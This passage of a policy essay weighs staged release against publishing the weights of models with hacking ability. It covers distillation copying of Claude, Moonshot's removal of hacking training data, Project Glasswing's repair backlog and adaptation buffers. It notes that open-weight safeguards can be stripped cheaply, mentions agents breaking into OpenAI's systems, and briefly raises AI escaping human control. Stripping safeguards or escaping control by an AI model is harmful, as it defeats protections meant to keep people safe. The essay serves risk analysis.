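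The effect on competing models may be smaller than those figures suggest. A model may learn more from its first million examples than from its tenth million, so losing 90% of the data could reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. Copiers may also find new methods, and they keep whatever they collected before October.

Vetting can protect a restricted model from much of this copying, but it doesn't protect models on general sale. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A developer that wants to limit a capability's spread therefore has to consider what its ordinary products reveal, as well as who can use its strongest one.

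Anthropic's main safety concern about copying is that a copy can have many of the original model's abilities without equally strong safeguards. Its example is Zhipu, a Chinese company it accuses of copying the hacking abilities of leading American models. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly accused Moonshot of using the best answers from Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose copying, since the copies compete with its products. But if the accusation against Moonshot is correct, some of Fable's abilities became permanently available when Moonshot published K3's weights.

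### A single step with no way back

Publishing a model's weights raises every measure of exposure at once. Anyone can then use the model as much as their computers allow and try to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite research in which safety training could be undone for a few hundred dollars. They therefore argue that tests of the published model are weak evidence about the altered versions that people will make from it.

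The dose can also increase after publication, although the weights stay the same, because computing power may become cheaper and people may build better tools around the model. The developer therefore has to compare the harmful level with the most that anyone will be able to do with the weights during their useful life. But defenders may improve their security in that time, and other models may make the published one less important.

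The harm from losing the power to withdraw a model depends on how soon an equally capable free model would have appeared anyway. Suppose a model turns out to be dangerous, and each month of access does 10 units of harm. If the developer hosts the model and discovers the danger after a month, it can stop the harm at 10 units. If it has published the weights, and an equally capable free model would have appeared seven months later, the extra harm comes to 70 units. If such a model already exists, publication may add almost no harm.

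A developer could host a model first and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. Moonshot AI does this, but only briefly. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives November 4 as the latest date for publishing the weights. That left at most 12 days to find problems. By comparison, OpenAI needed eight days to notice a break-in by agents on its own systems.

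### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking lessons

Moonshot relied more on changing the model than on the waiting period. While developing K3.1 Pro, it found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding exercises.

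The company measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
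| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

The reduction was modest. The full version would have solved 57.2 percentage points more tasks than K3, and the released version solves 47.7 points more, so Moonshot kept 83% of the increase in hacking ability.

Extra attempts might make up the difference. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 81% in three attempts would imply a 42% chance per attempt. Five attempts would then solve

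1 − 0.58⁵ = 93%

of the tasks, more than the full version solves in three. In practice, some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries. But Moonshot cannot limit the number of attempts on a downloaded copy.

Removing the training material still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the ability, and anyone who removes the refusals gets it at full strength. Moonshot weakened the ability itself, much as EMA expects drug companies to reformulate a tablet that releases its dose too quickly instead of relying on a warning. Someone could train the model further on security material to restore the ability, but that would take more work than using the model as it is.

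Moonshot justifies accepting a score as high as 81% on the basis of marginal risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company does not want its open models to be better at hacking than the best models already available. Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a more useful baseline for this purpose than closed models. Developers of closed models can filter requests and ban users, so a criminal may get less help from a stronger closed model than from a weaker model without those controls. K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points higher than V4.1-Flash with the hacking material, but scores about five points lower without it. By that measure, the published weights may add little to what attackers already have, although one internal test cannot show whether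 K3.1 Pro is better at other kinds of attack.

### The case for open release

Open weights cannot be withdrawn, which makes them dangerous but also dependable. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's customers lost both models at once. A hospital that scanned its software with a downloaded model could have carried on. It could also keep its code and records on its own computers instead of sending them to an AI company.

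Open weights also let people use a model when its developer lacks the computing capacity to meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after introducing K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other organisations with suitable computers could host the model. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, accept that open weights have other benefits, including independent safety checks and better support for neglected languages.

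In cybersecurity, the best argument for open models is that vetting leaves out many of the people who need help. Moonshot says open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Willison (2026) similarly argues from the Hugging Face incident that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. A small charity that would never qualify for Project Glasswing may still be a target, and it can download K3.1 Pro without approval.

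These benefits must be large enough to justify giving attackers the same model. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." The case for publishing a model is therefore much stronger if its abilities are limited than if it can break into well-defended networks. Toh and Jain themselves favour open weights for small teaching models, because even a version without safeguards could do little harm.

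A developer can apply the proposed test to open weights by treating publication as the largest possible dose. The model passes if unlimited use by anyone, with the safeguards removed, would add less harm than society is willing to accept. If it fails, the developer may still be able to release it in stages through a hosted service, but should not publish the weights until the model passes.

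## Whether defenders use the time that staging gains

A capability that fails the proposed test today may pass later if people become better able to withstand it. Something similar happens with phenobarbitone, a drug that prevents epileptic seizures. It leaves the body so slowly that a patient taking it daily needs 12 to 20 days to reach steady state. Reaching a typical concentration at once would take a dose of about 1.5 g, which could kill someone who isn't used to the drug. A patient who takes about 260 mg a day eventually has the same 1.5 g in the body, but becomes tolerant of the side effects as the level rises.

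Tolerance widens the therapeutic window by raising the harmful dose, and staged release could do the same for society. If hospitals and banks repair their software while only a few organisations have the hacking model, a later general release will do less harm.

Suppose the harm is proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of vulnerable systems. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, the developer can double the number of users every three months without increasing the harm. If defenders fix nothing, each doubling of users doubles the harm, and staging the release only delays it.

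Unlike a patient's body, which adapts to a drug by itself, a society becomes safer only if people improve its defenses. The public might instead get used to news of break-ins, accept more harm and stop demanding action, which would leave hospitals no safer.

The work also has a deadline, because the developer's restrictions stop protecting anyone once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Staging therefore has its full effect only if

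L > D

where L is the time until rival or open-weight models match the capability, and D is the time defenders need to find flaws, check them, write fixes and install them.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models matter most for L because nobody can filter what criminals ask them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months on its own index of overall capability.

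The lag in hacking seems somewhat longer. AISI estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so 93 days probably understates how far behind that model is at hacking.

Published test scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass. Three to seven months is a reasonable current estimate of L for hacking, with some chance that it is longer.

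Rival companies with closed models can catch up just as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after Project Glasswing began, although it restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

### Project Glasswing's fast discoveries and slow repairs

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and early on several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. In wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

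Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes a running count of the results. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early figures for reports and fixes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
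| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were fixed doubled, but the number without a fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week over this period, while Anthropic reported about 149. At 23 fixes a week, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

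That estimate is too pessimistic in some respects. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. Many other reports were only weeks old. Anthropic's public ledger listed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September. If all 629 fixes were for those flaws, which is the most favourable assumption, maintainers had repaired 27% of them by November. Almost three quarters would still be unrepaired after two months or more.

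Critics count fewer fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed".

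The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between early September and November. But repairs were continuing, though slowly. Anthropic's wider count, which Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put at 421 in September, rose by 208 in the same two months.

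Garrity's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to answer. By November, 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They judged that 19 were not security flaws and that the other six were minor.

Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But the firms had reviewed only about 17% of all findings, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. So maintainers could waste a great deal of work even when the confirmation rate is high.

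Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In October it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything, which moved those reports from Anthropic's queue to the projects' own.

Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws. The rates are not directly comparable, since the flaws may differ in difficulty, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own software without going through volunteers.

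The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Outsiders therefore see mainly the part of the project with the fewest paid staff, and the total benefit may be much larger than the ledger shows.

Money could speed up the open-source part. Besides its usage credits, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Maintainers can use models to find flaws and write fixes, but someone still has to check that a fix works and doesn't break anything else. The donations are more likely than the credits to pay for that person's time.

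### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, studied flaws disclosed over two years, using data from February 2026. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* adds that in any given month, nearly 40% of organisations had a known exploited flaw that had been unpatched for more than 45 days.

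Attackers are much faster than defenders. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026). A researcher told Axios that one attacker built a working exploit within nine hours of a critical flaw's disclosure (Axios, 2026).

A published fix can help attackers, because it shows which part of the program was faulty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working exploits. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. The method worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each time. Someone who delays an update may therefore be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

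These figures allow a rough estimate of how much protection a given lead provides. Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on the first day of a staged release and, once a fix appears, half of the systems still vulnerable install it every 107 days. The maintainer may take two weeks to write the fix, which Anthropic gives as the average for serious flaws, or 90 days, which is how long researchers usually wait before publishing an unfixed flaw.

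| Lead over open-weight models | Systems protected if the fix takes two weeks | Systems protected if the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 40% | 2% |
| 4 months | 50% | 19% |
| 7 months | 72% | 55% |
| 12 months | 90% | 83% |

The two-week average is probably too optimistic because it can only include flaws that maintainers have already fixed. The model may also overestimate how quickly the slowest organisations install updates, since some never do.

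If defenders need 90% of systems to be safe, then D is about a year and L is too short. Staging achieves its whole aim when L > D, but it can still be worthwhile when L is shorter, since a four-month lead that protects half of all systems prevents a good deal of harm.

Installing fixes faster would help more than modestly extending the lead. If half of the remaining systems installed the fix every 30 days, a lead of 93 days would protect 84% of them instead of 40%. Automatic updates could make that possible for phones and browsers, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on life-support equipment.

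Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may push well-staffed companies to write fixes sooner, but if a volunteer has dozens of reports waiting, attackers may learn the details before any fix exists.

Some of the necessary changes will take much longer than the lead defenders get from the staged release of one model. Experts told Axios that AI should eventually let developers write code without security flaws, but over the next two to three years they expected a gap between attackers starting to automate and defenders seeing the benefits.

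### The few flaws that attackers use

By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 publicly catalogued flaws for 2026, but defenders do not have to fix them all. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of known flaws.

Suppose attackers use 1.4% of flaws. That would be about 1,300 of the 2026 total, and if the share stayed the same, the number would grow as AI found more flaws. Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws that maintainers had not fixed, and 1.4% of those is only about 62. If maintainers knew which 62, they could remove most of the danger in a few weeks.

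Tsarfaty and Begam recommend prioritizing flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. Claude's severity ratings are a poor substitute because Claude rates so many findings high or critical that the ratings do little to help a maintainer choose between them. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in those two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

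By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the project. The count is not enough to show which explanation is right, or what attackers would have found with the same model.

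### Defenders outside the group

An organisation without early access gets some protection when those with access repair software that everyone uses. But it cannot search its own systems with the restricted model, so a general release exposes it to the full dose before it has built up much tolerance. Moody's analysts expect AI to make smaller companies more attractive targets by reducing the cost of an attack, and smaller companies are the least likely to be among the first 50 or 200 members.

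Early access is also a commercial advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products and gained months of experience with a tool that smaller competitors could not use. Anthropic reduced this problem in October by opening applications more widely. But Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still consider fixing flaws the real bottleneck. More members will find more flaws, but they will shorten D only if they also help to fix the flaws.

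Restriction can also give governments a say in who those members are. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", the Miami Herald reports. About 20 customers had approval at the start.

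OpenAI complied but objected to the method. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*). The company called the limit temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. It still defended its own phased release, saying that the model was much more capable and that some risks were uncertain.

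Officials wanted early access so they could identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies deployed the models widely. Governments may know about attackers' plans that companies can't see, and they have no sales to protect. But approving customers individually would be far too slow for the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic thinks need such tools.

The sharpest criticism that month concerned the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Journal reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

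Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak support Stamos's view of the size of the risk, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The government had less information when it imposed the controls. But until it lifted them, defenders could use neither model, while criminals could keep using whatever they had already downloaded. A restriction that stops defenders from working uses up L without reducing D.

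### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a more general case for using a temporary lead well. She begins by noting that the cost of training the most advanced model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. A system that once needed a world-class computing centre may run on a good home computer a couple of years later.

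Misuse depends on the second trend. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to attack a power grid, not the best one. To keep that ability away from everyone indefinitely, governments would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing power. Toner compares this to a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

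Toner proposes treating the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks.

The buffer can begin before anyone has built the model. If F is the warning time before the capability first appears, the condition becomes

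F + L > D

so developers can help by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier as well as by delaying their spread. Four months of lead and eight months of warning give defenders as much time as a one-year lead, provided they trust the forecast enough to act on it.

The idea has predecessors. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that changing how AI systems work was not enough and society had to adapt to them too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related argument that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

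Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposite view in a paper that Toner criticises. They want to prevent the spread of dangerous AI by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner would accept each of these measures as a way to buy time, but she disagrees with them about whether a society can rely on the measures permanently. The shrinking lag in hacking suggests that it cannot.

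Toner also says the strategy could fail if progress is so fast that several dangers arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case, L would be zero. Toner does not claim that adaptation will protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

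Project Glasswing is a practical test of Toner's argument, and so far it supports the argument only in part. Defenders used the buffer, and those with paid staff used it well. But the model found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them, so some of the buffer was wasted.

### Slower defences against biological attacks

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy and can be installed on millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to go through trials, be manufactured, and be given to people one at a time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and people in many poorer countries waited much longer. Those 11 months are longer than closed models' current lead over open-weight models in hacking.

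AI may help scientists design vaccines sooner, but they will still need to watch how people respond. Some harms, like the liver failure that the drug fialuridine caused, appear only after months. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, most of that wait would remain.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is quicker to introduce, but partial coverage works less well than it does in cybersecurity. A hospital that fixes a software flaw is safer from attacks through it even if other hospitals don't fix it, whereas an attacker can get around DNA screening by ordering from a company that doesn't screen. Screening therefore needs nearly every company to take part, which probably requires laws in many countries.

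Some biological defences have an advantage over software fixes because they work against many threats. A stockpile of protective masks helps against almost any airborne virus, even one nobody predicted. Toner also recommends broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, spare capacity to make vaccines, and better outbreak detection. These take longer to prepare than a fix for one software flaw, but one investment can remain useful through several generations of AI models.

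Governments should therefore start on biological defences well before a developer has a model to release. Toner thought the buffer for one danger, AI that helps novices create known pathogens, had already begun when OpenAI released Deep Research in early 2025. A developer that stages the release of a dangerous model over a few months will give vaccine makers very little of the time they need. It would have to limit the capability to a small vetted group, or withhold it, until those defences are ready.
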